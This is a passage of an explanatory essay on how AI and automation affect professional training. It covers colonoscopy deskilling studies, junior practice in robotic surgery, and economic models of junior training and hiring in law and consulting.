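Detection rates fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates. Doctors there may have had more skill to lose, but as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, the centres may also have had an unusually good first three months and then returned to normal. The rate fell by 15 percentage points for the five women and by 3 for the 14 men, so the average depends heavily on a few people.

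The biggest doubt about the finding is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, shortly after the AI arrived. That freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The study had no comparison centres without AI and no record of how long each withdrawal took. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

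The colonoscopies done with AI support the same conclusion. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when the AI was on, a lower rate than they had without it a few months earlier. AI normally raises the rate or leaves it unchanged. Perhaps the doctors had come to rely on the AI so much that they found less even with its help. But a change in the patients or the workload would lower the rates both with and without AI, even if the doctors had lost no skill.

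Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that if using AI makes doctors worse on days without it, trials that compare days with and without AI will exaggerate how much it helps. In a later reply to letters about the study, they described it as hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

All 19 doctors in the study were veterans, though it is sometimes cited as evidence about trainees. The editorial on the Japanese study even says that the fall was greatest among less experienced doctors. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades, so the doctors could probably still recognise an adenoma and may just have been searching less actively when no boxes appeared.

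### How AI could both train the eye and weaken the search

A trainee who overlooks a polyp usually doesn't find out unless a mentor is watching the same screen. AI marks the spot with a box almost at once, and the trainee can study it until they see the polyp. The trainee can get this quick feedback many times a day, on polyps of different shapes and in different light, which resembles deliberate practice.

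Computer-based lessons can improve this kind of recognition. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which 28 people learned to read images from a swallowed camera capsule. Their average test score rose from 39.5% to 54.4% after training. In another experiment, eight trainees became faster at finding growths in the pancreas on ultrasound. Neither experiment had a comparison group that received other lessons, and both used recorded images, so learners didn't have to steer a camera or look after a patient.

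The AI's box works as feedback only if the trainee has already searched that part of the screen. If it appears first, the trainee sees the answer before looking for it, as the Turkish students did when a chatbot solved their practice problems. In a letter about Budzyń's study, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when they had AI, and the doctors mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. Levartovsky and Kopylov conclude that doctors start looking for boxes instead of polyps, and fear that trainees may never develop a good search pattern.

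Shorter eye movements may be harmless while the AI is running. In another of the letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may spend less effort scanning the picture and more on exposing the bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth, which they call "skill reallocation". This shift becomes dangerous when the AI is off or wrong and the doctor doesn't go back to scanning.

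Recognising a polyp and searching for one are different skills, so AI could improve recognition while weakening search. Beginners have a lot to learn about what polyps look like, so the feedback might outweigh any harm to their searching, while experienced doctors have less to gain from it. This would explain why the AI-trained beginners in Poland did better alone and the experienced doctors did worse.

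Timing could also matter, because the doctors in Budzyń's study were still using AI on other days, whereas those in Pedersen's had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that reliance may fade after doctors stop using AI, in which case their searching might recover within weeks or months.

This account fits most of the results, but it is a guess made after seeing them. It doesn't easily explain why the doctors in Japan who were better at finding polyps improved and the weaker ones didn't. AI may also have had little effect in either Polish case. One result could come from differences between the six doctors, and the other from the suspension of the screening programme.

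### A trial that could separate the two effects

Altal and colleagues propose randomly assigning trainees to learn with or without AI, then testing them all during a period without it. They would measure how many adenomas and flat lesions the trainees find, how thoroughly they expose the colon wall and, if possible, where they look. Because doctors differ so much, the trial would need dozens of trainees, however many patients each examined.

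Detection rates alone couldn't show whether training with AI improves recognition but weakens searching, because the two effects might cancel out. Researchers could test recognition with recorded colonoscopies, in which someone else has already exposed the colon wall and every trainee sees the same polyps. They could test searching during real examinations by tracking trainees' eyes and measuring how much of the wall they expose. If both effects exist, trainees who learned with AI should do better on the recordings and worse on the measures of searching. Repeating the tests after several months would show whether either effect lasts.

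A third group could use software that waits a few seconds before drawing its box, so that the trainee has to look first. Altal and colleagues suggest something similar for classifying polyps, where the trainee would commit to an answer before the AI shows its own. Comparing this group with trainees who see the box immediately would test whether the order matters, and might be more useful to hospitals than delaying trainees' access to AI.

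No study yet can settle whether never-skilling happens. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence on clinicians' skill after using AI and found only the study by Budzyń and colleagues, whose doctors had learned colonoscopy long before AI arrived. Even the inexperienced doctors in Norway had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. Orzeszko and colleagues came closest by comparing people who had trained with AI to people who had trained without it. They found the opposite of never-skilling, but only three of their doctors had trained with AI, too few to rule it out for everyone else. Research cited by Altal and colleagues found that trainees' detection rates predict their later performance and improve little after training ends, so any gap in skill that AI leaves could last for much of a career.

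## Surgical trainees who lost their place in robotic operations

Surgical trainees lost much of their practice when hospitals introduced the da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot. Its four arms hold instruments inside the patient, and a surgeon controlling them from a console can do most of an operation without anyone else's hands. The arms move only when the surgeon moves the controls, so the robot takes over none of the surgeon's job, whereas polyp-detecting AI takes over a small part of a doctor's.

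### Open and robotic operations

In an open operation, the surgeon works through a large cut and needs an assistant, usually a resident, for most of the procedure. Residents start with easier tasks, such as the last stitches, and move on to harder ones, much like the apprentice tailors Lave studied.

In a robotic operation, the surgeon sits about 15 feet from the patient. The resident either stands at the bedside, clearing smoke and fluid with a suction tool, or sits at a second console and waits for a turn.

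Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, compared the two in *Shadow Learning* (2018), which appeared in *Administrative Science Quarterly*'s March 2019 issue. The research took more than two years and included watching hundreds of operations at five American hospitals and interviewing surgeons and residents at 13 others (Beane, 2018, *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*).

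*Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) gives the example of a senior resident who leads much of an open prostate operation. Six months later, in a four-hour robotic one, she is unlikely to operate for more than 15 minutes, or a sixteenth of the time. In UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), Beane put the general loss at "ten to twenty times less practice". The two figures roughly agree, but the first comes from an illustrative story and the second from a remark to a university news office, so measurements from the robots are better evidence.

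The practice residents did get was also worse. Senior surgeons corrected them constantly and very publicly, and often took back control, which Beane calls "helicopter teaching". One resident compared losing the robot's controls to being "a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap". In open surgery, a resident who makes a mistake usually keeps working.

Such comments can be frequent. *Development of a Classification System for Live Surgical Feedback* counted 3,711 pieces of feedback in later recordings of 29 robotic teaching operations, about one every 67 seconds. Immediate feedback is part of deliberate practice, so the number alone doesn't show bad teaching. But the resident also needs the chance to try again, and loses it when the surgeon takes over.

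### Shadow learning

Only a minority of the residents became competent with the robot. They learned in ways that went against the norms of surgical training, mostly out of sight, which Beane calls shadow learning. People did not forbid or punish it, but they did not discuss it openly.

Some of these residents had begun to specialise in robotic surgery in medical school, and their general training suffered. Others practised for long hours on simulators and watched operations on YouTube, although the profession valued practice on real patients. Many also operated near the limit of their ability with little expert oversight.

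Urology residents sometimes got practice operating with the robot by working in departments where the senior surgeons were less skilled with it. These surgeons knew that experts had trained the residents, so they were more willing to let the residents operate and even asked for their advice. They were also less able to notice when a resident's work was poor.

Shadow learning probably worked because it gave residents many attempts at difficult steps and time to recover from their own mistakes, which the approved route no longer did. Senior surgeons also gave more console time to residents who could already operate well, so early success led to more practice. But residents chose these methods themselves, and those who did may have been more talented or determined to begin with.

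The other residents got less practice as a result, because console time in each operation is limited. The successful shadow learners became highly specialised, although most were heading for jobs that required general skills. Both groups posed a risk to patients. A shadow learner might operate without an expert watching closely, and Beane acknowledges that such practices can cause harm. One senior surgeon said of graduates from top programmes, "I mean these guys can't do it," but residents who hadn't learned robotic surgery could still legally perform it once they finished training.

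Residents also had to learn open surgery at the same time, and Beane found that many mastered neither method. *Robotic Cholecystectomy* (2026), a review of robotic gallbladder removal, describes a similar worry that residents may lose basic skills in laparoscopic surgery, which uses hand-held instruments through small cuts, because of time spent on the robot.

### When the surgeon no longer needs help

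In open surgery, a resident gets practice even if nobody is thinking about training, because the surgeon can't finish the operation alone. In robotic surgery, the resident operates only if the surgeon decides to hand over the controls, even though the resident will be slower and make more mistakes. Practice now depends on the surgeon's generosity and the day's schedule. *Teaching landscape of robotic anatomic lung resection* (Bagrodia, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) summarises interviews by Wang and colleagues in which surgeons said they decided whether to hand over the controls based mainly on the resident's training and the pressure to finish on time.

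The robot's controls don't seem to be so hard to learn that surgeons have good reason to keep beginners off it. *Shortening surgical training through robotics* (Gall, Alrawashdeh and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which surgical trainees had six hours of simulator practice in either robotic or laparoscopic surgery, then performed three tasks on cadavers. The robotic group's median score was 27 out of 30, compared with 18 for the laparoscopic group. However, a few tasks on a cadaver are much easier than a whole operation on a patient.

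Surgeons still need someone at the bedside, but that work teaches a resident little about operating. It can also keep the resident away from the console, much as wrapping meat kept Lave and Wenger's apprentice butchers away from the cutters. One transplant and liver surgery programme brought in trained assistants for the bedside work. According to *Bedside assistant models in robotic abdominal and pelvic surgery* (2026), the share of operations with such an assistant rose from 17% to 95%. When fellows (surgeons in advanced training) were present, they acted as primary surgeon in 94% of operations, up from 19%. Other things may have changed at the same time, and the programme didn't report how long the fellows spent at the controls. But the size of the change suggests that hospitals can give trainees back a good deal of practice by assigning the bedside work to someone else.

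Trainees also operate less for reasons other than the robot. *Models and Metrics for Medical Education in Urology* (2025) cites a 44% fall in the operations that urology residents complete on their own, including scrotal surgery, which surgeons normally do without a robot. Some of the loss that Beane saw may therefore be part of a wider decline in how much surgeons let residents do.

### How much trainees operate now

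The da Vinci robot records who is moving its instruments, so researchers no longer have to rely on what residents remember. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* (Guo, Elharake and colleagues, 2026) analyzes these records from 59 lung operations at Ohio State University in 2022 and 2023. *Residents underestimate their robotic performance* (Yoder, Elson and colleagues, 2024) covers 66 reports from a community hospital in Cincinnati, mostly on hernia repairs and other abdominal operations.

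| | Guo and colleagues | Yoder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure measures | Average share of the time spent moving instruments | Median share of console time, in bands |
| Junior trainees | 2% | 0–25% |
| Senior trainees | 23% | 51–75% |

The senior trainees at Ohio State did more than half of the active work in only 6 of their 42 operations. They did 42% of the work of cutting a ligament below the lung, one of the simpler steps, and 14% of the work of freeing the pulmonary artery, where a slip can cause severe bleeding. Four of the eight were visiting from another specialty, which probably lowered their average share. Several of the researchers worked for Intuitive, the company that makes the robot.

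The Cincinnati results show that robotic surgery doesn't have to exclude trainees. Senior residents there did 26–50% of even complex operations. However, residents chose which operations to report, and surgeons may have shared the controls more because they knew about the study.

Residents in Cincinnati also tended to underestimate their share, which they put at no more than a quarter of a simple operation before the measurements began. Surveys may therefore exaggerate the problem, but their results are still discouraging. In *Need for formalized robotic training and curriculum in obstetrics and gynecology residency* (2024), 93% of 75 American residents said their programme let them use the console, but 60% had never done half an operation on it. Some of these were still in their first years of residency. In *Current training landscape for novice robotic surgeons* (2025), an international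 survey in urology, hospitals most often opened only about 20–30% of their robotic cancer operations to beginners.

### Two consoles

A second console lets a surgeon and a trainee share an operation, each with a full set of controls. The surgeon can point things out on the trainee's screen and take over immediately.

Bagrodia and colleagues examined robot records of 43,507 lung operations in the United States in 2021 and 2022. The second console was active in 43% of all the operations and in 76% of those at teaching hospitals. Of the 868 surgeons, 36% never used one. The records don't show whether a hospital owned a second console, or whether the person sitting at it did any operating. At Ohio State, every operation had two consoles, but the senior trainees did less than a quarter of the work.

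Rahul, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents*, found 12 studies of dual-console systems. In the only randomised study, 40 medical students in a laboratory tied knots about equally fast with one console or two.

In a comparison of 126 robotic hysterectomies, fellows operated for a median of 54 minutes with two consoles and 39 with one. The review is inconsistent about whether this difference remained significant after adjustment for case difficulty. Operations with two consoles also took longer, a median of 179 minutes against 142, so the fellows' share of the time was only slightly higher, at about 30% against 27% when calculated from the medians. A second console makes it safer to let a trainee start, but it also makes helicopter teaching easier, and surgeons took over more often when they had their own controls.

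Longer operations may partly explain why surgeons hold back from giving trainees more of the work. In the national records, median console time for lung operations was 124 minutes with the second console active and 105 without it. Guo and colleagues found no link between a trainee's share of the work and the length or cost of the operation, although blood loss was slightly higher when trainees did more. Their trainees did so little of the work that the study provides little evidence about what would happen if they did most of it.

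### Simulators and pass marks

Surgical trainees, like pilots, can practise on simulators, repeating a movement without keeping a patient or a surgeon waiting. Many programmes require trainees to reach a set score on the simulator before they use the real controls.

The review *Training in robotic-assisted surgery* found 45 studies on whether simulator skill carries over to the operating theatre. In 37 of them (82%), better simulator performance went with better operating. This is encouraging, but the count doesn't show how large the benefit is, and people with steady hands may do well in both places. The results also vary by task. *Effectiveness of Simulation-Based Training in Urology* (2025) describes one study in which robotic simulator scores predicted how well surgeons joined the bladder to the urethra, and another in which laparoscopic simulator scores didn't predict performance in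 kidney operations on pigs.

*From Thoracotomy to Robotic Platforms in Thoracic Surgery* (2026) summarises randomised trials of robotic simulators, which mainly show that practising on a simulator improves scores on the simulator. The better evidence on patients comes from laparoscopic surgery. *Transferability of Simulation-Based Training in Laparoscopic Surgeries* (2020) includes a trial by Zendejas and colleagues with 50 trainee surgeons. Half practised hernia repair on a model until they reached a required standard, and the others trained in the usual way. The first group then operated faster and better on real patients, who had fewer complications.

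That is good evidence for a pass mark, at least for a common operation that a model can reproduce well. But passing on the simulator doesn't get a trainee a turn at the console. The Ohio State trainees had all passed a 13-part simulator course and assisted at the bedside in ten operations. Beane recommends that learners struggle near the limit of their ability in real work, not only in simulations, and a simulator can at best prepare them for that.

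Many trainees get little simulator practice. *Robotic thoracic surgery training in the UK and Republic of Ireland* (2026) reports a median of five hours in total. Only 9 of the 58 trainees whose departments did robotic surgery said they had a structured programme for learning it.

### Logged cases and recorded operations

Training bodies often set a minimum number of operations that trainees must log before they qualify. This gives a programme a reason to find cases for everyone, including residents whom surgeons would otherwise pass over, but it doesn't increase the number of cases available. *National Trends in Radical Hysterectomy at Gynecologic Oncology Fellowship Training Programs* (2026) compares American fellows' logs with a newly proposed minimum of ten radical hysterectomies, whether robotic or not. Among fellows who graduated in 2025, those at the 10th percentile had logged six.

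A count of operations also gives little information about what the trainee did in each. Guo and colleagues suggest using the robot's records to check that trainees performed the important steps. Nobody yet knows what share of the work to require. An expert finishes a step faster and with less movement than a beginner, so dividing the work equally wouldn't produce equal times.

The same systems can record video for a trainee and mentor to review later, when no patient is waiting. Some of Beane's shadow learners annotated their own recordings and learned by sorting the steps, errors and surprises. Not all programmes offer this. In *A systematic review of robotic colorectal surgery programs worldwide* (2025), only two of six programmes described how they gave trainees feedback, and both used video. AI can also provide some feedback. *Status of the application of artificial intelligence (AI)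 in robotic surgical skills* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI feedback improved needle handling among trainees who had started out weaker. Better needle handling doesn't mean a trainee can complete an operation, and neither review shows that feedback on recordings makes trainees safer surgeons.

### From operating theatres to other workplaces

Beane's study is an ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time watching people at work. This method is good for finding out how something happens. A survey could have shown that residents lacked robotic skill, but it would probably have missed the urology residents looking for less expert surgeons. However, observing 5 hospitals and interviewing people at 13 more can't show how common a problem is, even within surgery. All 18 were leading American teaching hospitals, and the Cincinnati residents had a quite different experience.

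Beane argues that the same thing happens in other jobs, and cites research by Callen Anthony at an investment bank. Junior analysts there pulled reports from software and passed them to senior partners, who valued the companies without the juniors' help. This saved the partners' time and reduced the risk of beginners' mistakes. One group instead did the analysis together. They worked more slowly and made errors that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned how to value a company. They also discovered that different software packages sometimes valued the same company billions of dollars apart, a kind of fault that a supervisor of automation needs to notice.

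The bank case makes it plausible that experts elsewhere will stop involving novices once they can manage without them. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Beane picked cases that resembled surgery. But the bank's software did calculations by itself, and a coding agent can do a junior programmer's whole task, so novices in those jobs may lose practice both because the machine does their work and because the expert no longer needs them. In surgery, only the second reason can apply. A junior programmer might regain some of the practice lost to the machine by learning to use AI more thoughtfully, but a resident can't practise on a patient until a surgeon gives up the controls.

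## Law and consulting, where junior work paid for training

Law firms and consultancies used to have a commercial reason to give juniors practice, because clients paid for the work. That reason weakens if a partner can get the same work from AI, much as surgeons had less reason to involve residents once surgical robots let them operate without an assistant.

### The old exchange

Junior lawyers looked up cases, reviewed documents and wrote first drafts of contracts. Junior consultants collected data, built spreadsheets and prepared slides. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano writes that a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. At 2,000 hours a year, that comes to $800,000 to $1.2 million if clients pay for every hour, more than the associate's salary.

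Seniors did much of their teaching by correcting drafts. According to *How to build judgment when AI does the work* (2026), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, managers' edits showed juniors how the managers thought. A junior who had chosen a clause and saw a partner strike it out could work out what was wrong with it. If AI writes the draft, the partner corrects choices that the junior never made.

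### What AI does now and how firms have responded

AI tools can draft standard contracts and do much of the due diligence for a merger, in which lawyers search a company's documents for problems. Garicano reports that the tools review in minutes what used to take weeks. McKinsey's in-house tool, Lilli, answers about half a million queries a month and supposedly saves consultants 30% of their research time. It also makes slides, and Kate Smaje, the firm's head of technology, said McKinsey does not need "armies of business analysts creating PowerPoints."

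AI has taken over less of the senior work. In *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026) say that in litigation strategy and client advice, AI helps with research but doesn't replace judgement. Juniors used to reach that work only after years of the research and drafting that AI now does.

Some employers are redesigning junior jobs. McKinsey Quarterly's *Building expertise in the age of AI* recommends an "answer key" method, in which a junior attempts a task, AI grades the attempt, and a manager discusses the differences. At one property firm, an AI agent could already write fuller market assessments than a beginner. The firm still had juniors walk the neighbourhoods, write their own assessments and compare them with the agent's. Bank of America uses simulations to give junior bankers some of the experience they once got from routine work. IMD describes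 firms that keep certain tasks away from AI because juniors learn by doing them.

None of these employers has reported whether its juniors became better at the job, and IMD considers it too early to know what works. The best support for the answer-key method is an experiment cited by McKinsey Quarterly, in which first-year medical students spent five days answering case questions and getting automated feedback. They then outperformed second-year students at diagnosing the conditions they had practised, and still did so two weeks later. That is encouraging for a narrow set of diagnoses, but advising on a merger is much less predictable.

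McKinsey Quarterly also suggests measuring progress by how much the gap between the junior's attempt and the AI's answer narrows. This measure could reward mis-skilling, because a junior who has absorbed the AI's mistakes would also produce answers closer to the AI's.

### Garicano and Rayo's model of the bargain

Firms may do less of this teaching if it is no longer profitable. Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* models when it is profitable, and Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains the model without the mathematics.

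Novices have no money to pay for training and can't simply promise to pay later, so they work for less than their work is worth in exchange for being taught. A novice who learned everything in the first month could leave and sell the skill elsewhere, so experts teach slowly and profit from the novice's work in the meantime.

AI changes the bargain by raising the floor, the skill level at which a novice becomes more useful than AI alone. Work below that level no longer earns the expert anything, so the novice has less to offer in exchange for training. AI can also raise the ceiling, the value of what a fully trained person produces with its help. A higher ceiling makes the training worth more to novices, so they will work longer to get it, and it makes advanced trainees more valuable to the expert.

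Whether training survives depends on the ratio of the ceiling to the floor. Garicano and Rayo show that a career is at least as profitable as it was before AI if this ratio exceeds e (about 2.718). Garicano's slides, *AI and the Future of Talent* (2025), define the ceiling as the value of an AI-assisted expert and the floor as the value of AI alone. The later version of the paper instead compares a fully trained person with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

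### A law firm with invented numbers

A simplified calculation with invented figures shows where e comes from. Suppose every lawyer gets the same basic salary. The firm keeps the value of the lawyer's work above that salary during training, and the lawyer keeps it afterwards. A fully trained lawyer produces $300,000 a year above the salary, and both sides discount future income at a continuous rate of 20% a year.

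An associate can leave at any time and earn the value of what they can already do. Someone who could earn $200,000 elsewhere would wait about two years for $300,000, but no longer. If T years of training remain, the associate will stay only if their current output is no higher than

300,000 × e^(−0.2T)

The firm therefore lets the associate's output grow at 20% a year, just slowly enough to keep them. Because the firm discounts the future at the same rate, every year of training is worth as much to it today as the first. Its total gain is the starting output times the number of years:

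gain = T × 300,000 × e^(−0.2T)

This is largest when T = 1/0.2, or five years. The associate then starts at 300,000/e, or about $110,000. The associate would leave too soon if the firm taught more at the start, and would produce too little if it taught less.

If AI does all the work of anyone producing less than $200,000, the firm has to bring new associates up to that level before they are useful, and can then keep them for only two years. In the table, recruiting an associate and getting them started costs $450,000.

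| | Before AI | AI raises the floor | AI raises the floor and the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained lawyer's yearly output | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Floor set by AI | None | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Ceiling divided by floor | – | 1.5 | 3 |
| Associate's starting output | $110,000 | $200,000 | $221,000 |
| Years of training | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Firm's gain from training | $552,000 | $405,000 | $1,104,000 |
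| Gain minus the $450,000 cost | $102,000 | −$45,000 | $654,000 |

The firm would always prefer to start an associate at 1/e, or about 37%, of a trained lawyer's output. AI prevents this only when its floor is above that point, which happens when the ceiling is less than e times the floor. Even then, training may still be worthwhile for the firm, as the two-year training would be if starting an associate cost $300,000 instead of $450,000.

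The calculation puts no limit on how fast the firm can train associates. If they need several years of practice to reach the new floor, the firm has to support them for years while they earn it nothing, so training is less likely to be profitable than the table suggests.

Kellogg Insight describes some ways to fund training when junior work no longer pays for it. Trainees could accept lower pay for longer after training, governments could offer grants or loans, and universities could bring students closer to the minimum skill level firms need before they start work. Singapore already refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training, according to Garicano. Trainee pilots often pay for their first lessons themselves, so their training never depended on airlines having simple work for them.

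### Why a firm may leave the training to others

Garicano explains part of the problem with an older argument by the economist Gary Becker. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 on training that makes an associate worth $40,000 a year more to any law firm. A rival that spent nothing can offer the associate a $40,000 raise. The first firm must then match the raise or lose the associate, and either way it doesn't recover its money. Billable junior work eased this problem because associates covered the cost of their training while they were being trained.

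McKinsey Quarterly argues that training built on a firm's own cases and methods is partly specific to that firm, so it is worth less to a rival. This is probably true of knowledge about the firm's clients and procedures, but the ability to notice a dangerous clause in a contract is useful at any firm. A firm can also hope to hire people trained elsewhere. If most firms do that, the profession runs short of experienced people, even though each firm made a sensible decision.

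### Ide's argument about who learns from whom

Training can also get worse while the number of junior jobs stays the same. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Novices do routine tasks for an expert and become as skilled as that expert by picking up their tacit knowledge, the practical judgement that is hard to write down.

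Suppose there are 12 novices and 12 experts, and the best four experts have skills of 100, 90, 80 and 70. Each expert needs four novices per project, so the top three experts hire all 12. Novices reach the skill of the expert who trains them, so the next generation's average skill is 90. Then automation cuts the number of novices needed per project to three. The top three experts hire nine, and the fourth-best expert can now hire the other three. All the novices still have jobs and the economy produces more, but the next generation's average skill is 85. Those who learned from the fourth-best expert will later pass on less to their own novices.

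The effect reverses if automation saves the best experts a lot of time. If each could run two projects, with three novices on each project, the top two would hire all 12 novices, and the average would rise to 95. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the first case better, but calls that evidence preliminary.

Novices would gain a lot from training with the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against their future skill, and wages can't fall below zero. They can therefore offer only their labour, which automation makes less valuable. The best experts don't count the income their former novices will earn later, so they provide too few training places.

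The model assumes that novices copy their mentor's skill exactly and learn equally from every routine task, though Ide also examines versions without these assumptions. Direct evidence on where displaced juniors go is scarce. Ide cites anecdotal reports of graduates joining mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them.

### How much a reliable tool leaves people to learn

Firms that keep hiring juniors still have to decide how much of the work to leave to AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models this decision for workers who are less capable than the AI when it functions but have to do the task alone when it fails. Involving these workers more lowers output now but builds the skill they need for those failures. Shell involves early-career employees by requiring them to frame a problem before they use AI.

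In the model, the amount a worker learns in one period is

learning = φ × h × r × (1 − r) × gap

Here φ is the rate of learning, and h is the worker's involvement, from 0 to 1. The AI's reliability, r, is the probability that it works. The gap is the difference in ability between the AI and the worker. The table lists r × (1 − r) and two other assumptions that Singh and colleagues consider.

| Reliability | Learning needs both success and failure: r × (1 − r) | Learning comes only from failures: 1 − r | Learning comes only from working AI: r |
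|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With the same involvement and the same gap, a worker whose tool works 99% of the time learns only about 4% as much as one whose tool works half the time. Workers also lose skill when they leave tasks to a working AI. In one illustration by Singh and colleagues, where the rate of learning is 0.5 and the rate of loss is 0.3, a worker needs an involvement of 0.55 to keep their skill steady when the tool is 50% reliable, 0.86 at 90% and 0.98 at 99%. An employer whose tool rarely fails would have to involve people in nearly everything to keep them ready for the failures.

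This result depends on the assumption that people need both a working tool to learn from and failures to practise on. Singh and colleagues chose the product as a simple way to express this, and didn't estimate it from data. If people could learn just by watching good AI work, a more reliable tool would teach them more, as the last column shows. The experiments with students suggest this sometimes happens. Undergraduates learned an unfamiliar topic better with AI, while the Turkish students who got answers from a chatbot learned less.

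The model also leaves out the supervisor's task of noticing plausible mistakes, because the worker takes over whenever the AI fails. It counts only failures that occur in real work, but employers can also stage failures for practice, as airlines do in simulators.

A firm whose workers can't leave would involve its least skilled workers the most, because they are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level. If workers can change jobs, firms may also compete by offering work that builds skill, provided they can't outbid each other on pay. Such work attracts people already close to the AI's level, since extra skill raises their future pay the most. Competition for staff could therefore encourage training, contrary to Becker's prediction, but direct it away from beginners. If workers care little about the skill a job builds, competition reduces training, as Becker expected.

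### Whether there are fewer junior jobs

The best-known evidence comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed firms employing 3.5 to 5 million people in total. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations was therefore about 81% (0.89/1.10) of what it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations.

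That shortfall of 19% was up from 15% in July 2025. Firms were mainly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

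Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. It is also larger in their sample than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the new results, adds that estimates that account for firm-wide changes in hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

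The gap remained when the researchers accounted for occupations' exposure to higher interest rates, which could also have made companies cut hiring. It also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

Remote work has stronger support as a rival explanation. Unemployment among recent graduates aged 22 to 27 was 5.6% in March 2026, up from 3.6% in March 2019, according to the New York Fed (2026), part of the US central bank. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, a post on the New York Fed's blog, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. The rise occurred mainly in jobs that people can do from home, where firms may avoid beginners because they are harder to teach at a distance. This estimate is rough and covers a period before most companies had capable AI agents. Brynjolfsson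 and colleagues still found their gap after accounting for remote work.

Employers may be hiring fewer people overall. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) finds low hiring across industries, including those that employ few young graduates, and describes this as a more likely cause than AI. The information sector, which many consider especially exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates.

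In October 2025, Yale's Budget Lab reported little sign that AI had affected the labour market as a whole. The mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but the faster change began before AI was in wide use, according to the findings reposted in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). Exposure to AI had no visible link with changes in employment. The mix had shifted slightly more among people aged 20 to 24, which the researchers thought might reflect a weak job market, according to Workplace Insight's *Yale study finds little evidence that AI is taking people's jobs*.

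More recent figures are mixed too. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. They found some link with remote work. But a Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), reports that among new graduates from the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%.

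These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop isn't unemployed, so Fairlie and Wu's measure wouldn't register the lost analyst job. The payroll study would register it, and the fall in earnings in the Census paper comes partly from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. Firms are probably hiring fewer beginners for the kinds of work AI can do, but it is uncertain how much of the decline AI has caused.

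Some companies are increasing or maintaining their junior hiring. IBM plans to triple its graduate hiring in 2026, having warned that cuts now would leave it short of experienced managers within a few years. Dropbox is taking on 25% more interns and graduates, partly because these recruits are used to AI. Bank of America is keeping its intake of interns and campus recruits at nearly 4,000.

### Less learning within a job

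Employment figures don't measure how much people learn on the job, because a firm can hire more juniors and give each of them less practice. McKinsey Quarterly cites a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders, in which nearly three times as many expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected a decrease. Yet a third of employers said AI had already reduced the basic tasks that juniors learn from.

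Emanuel and colleagues measured a loss of this kind at a large company, caused by distance between teammates rather than by AI. Employees who sat beside their teammates got more feedback on their work than those even a short distance away, and younger employees lost the most from being apart. When everyone later worked from home, those who had sat beside their teammates produced better work. Payroll records would not have shown this difference, since both groups were employed.

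IBM has also shifted its junior developers' time from routine coding toward work with clients and other teams. They may learn more about what clients need and less about how the software works. IBM's hiring figures can't show whether these developers will be able to recognize bad code written by an AI system.

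## Which of aviation's remedies work in other professions

Other professions lack most of the conditions that help airlines train people to supervise automation. One of these conditions is binding rules. American law requires every airline to train its pilots in a simulator, so no airline can undercut its rivals by skipping the training. Law firms have no such rule, so a firm that pays juniors to draft contracts without AI can be undercut by firms that don't.

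### What makes the job easier for airlines

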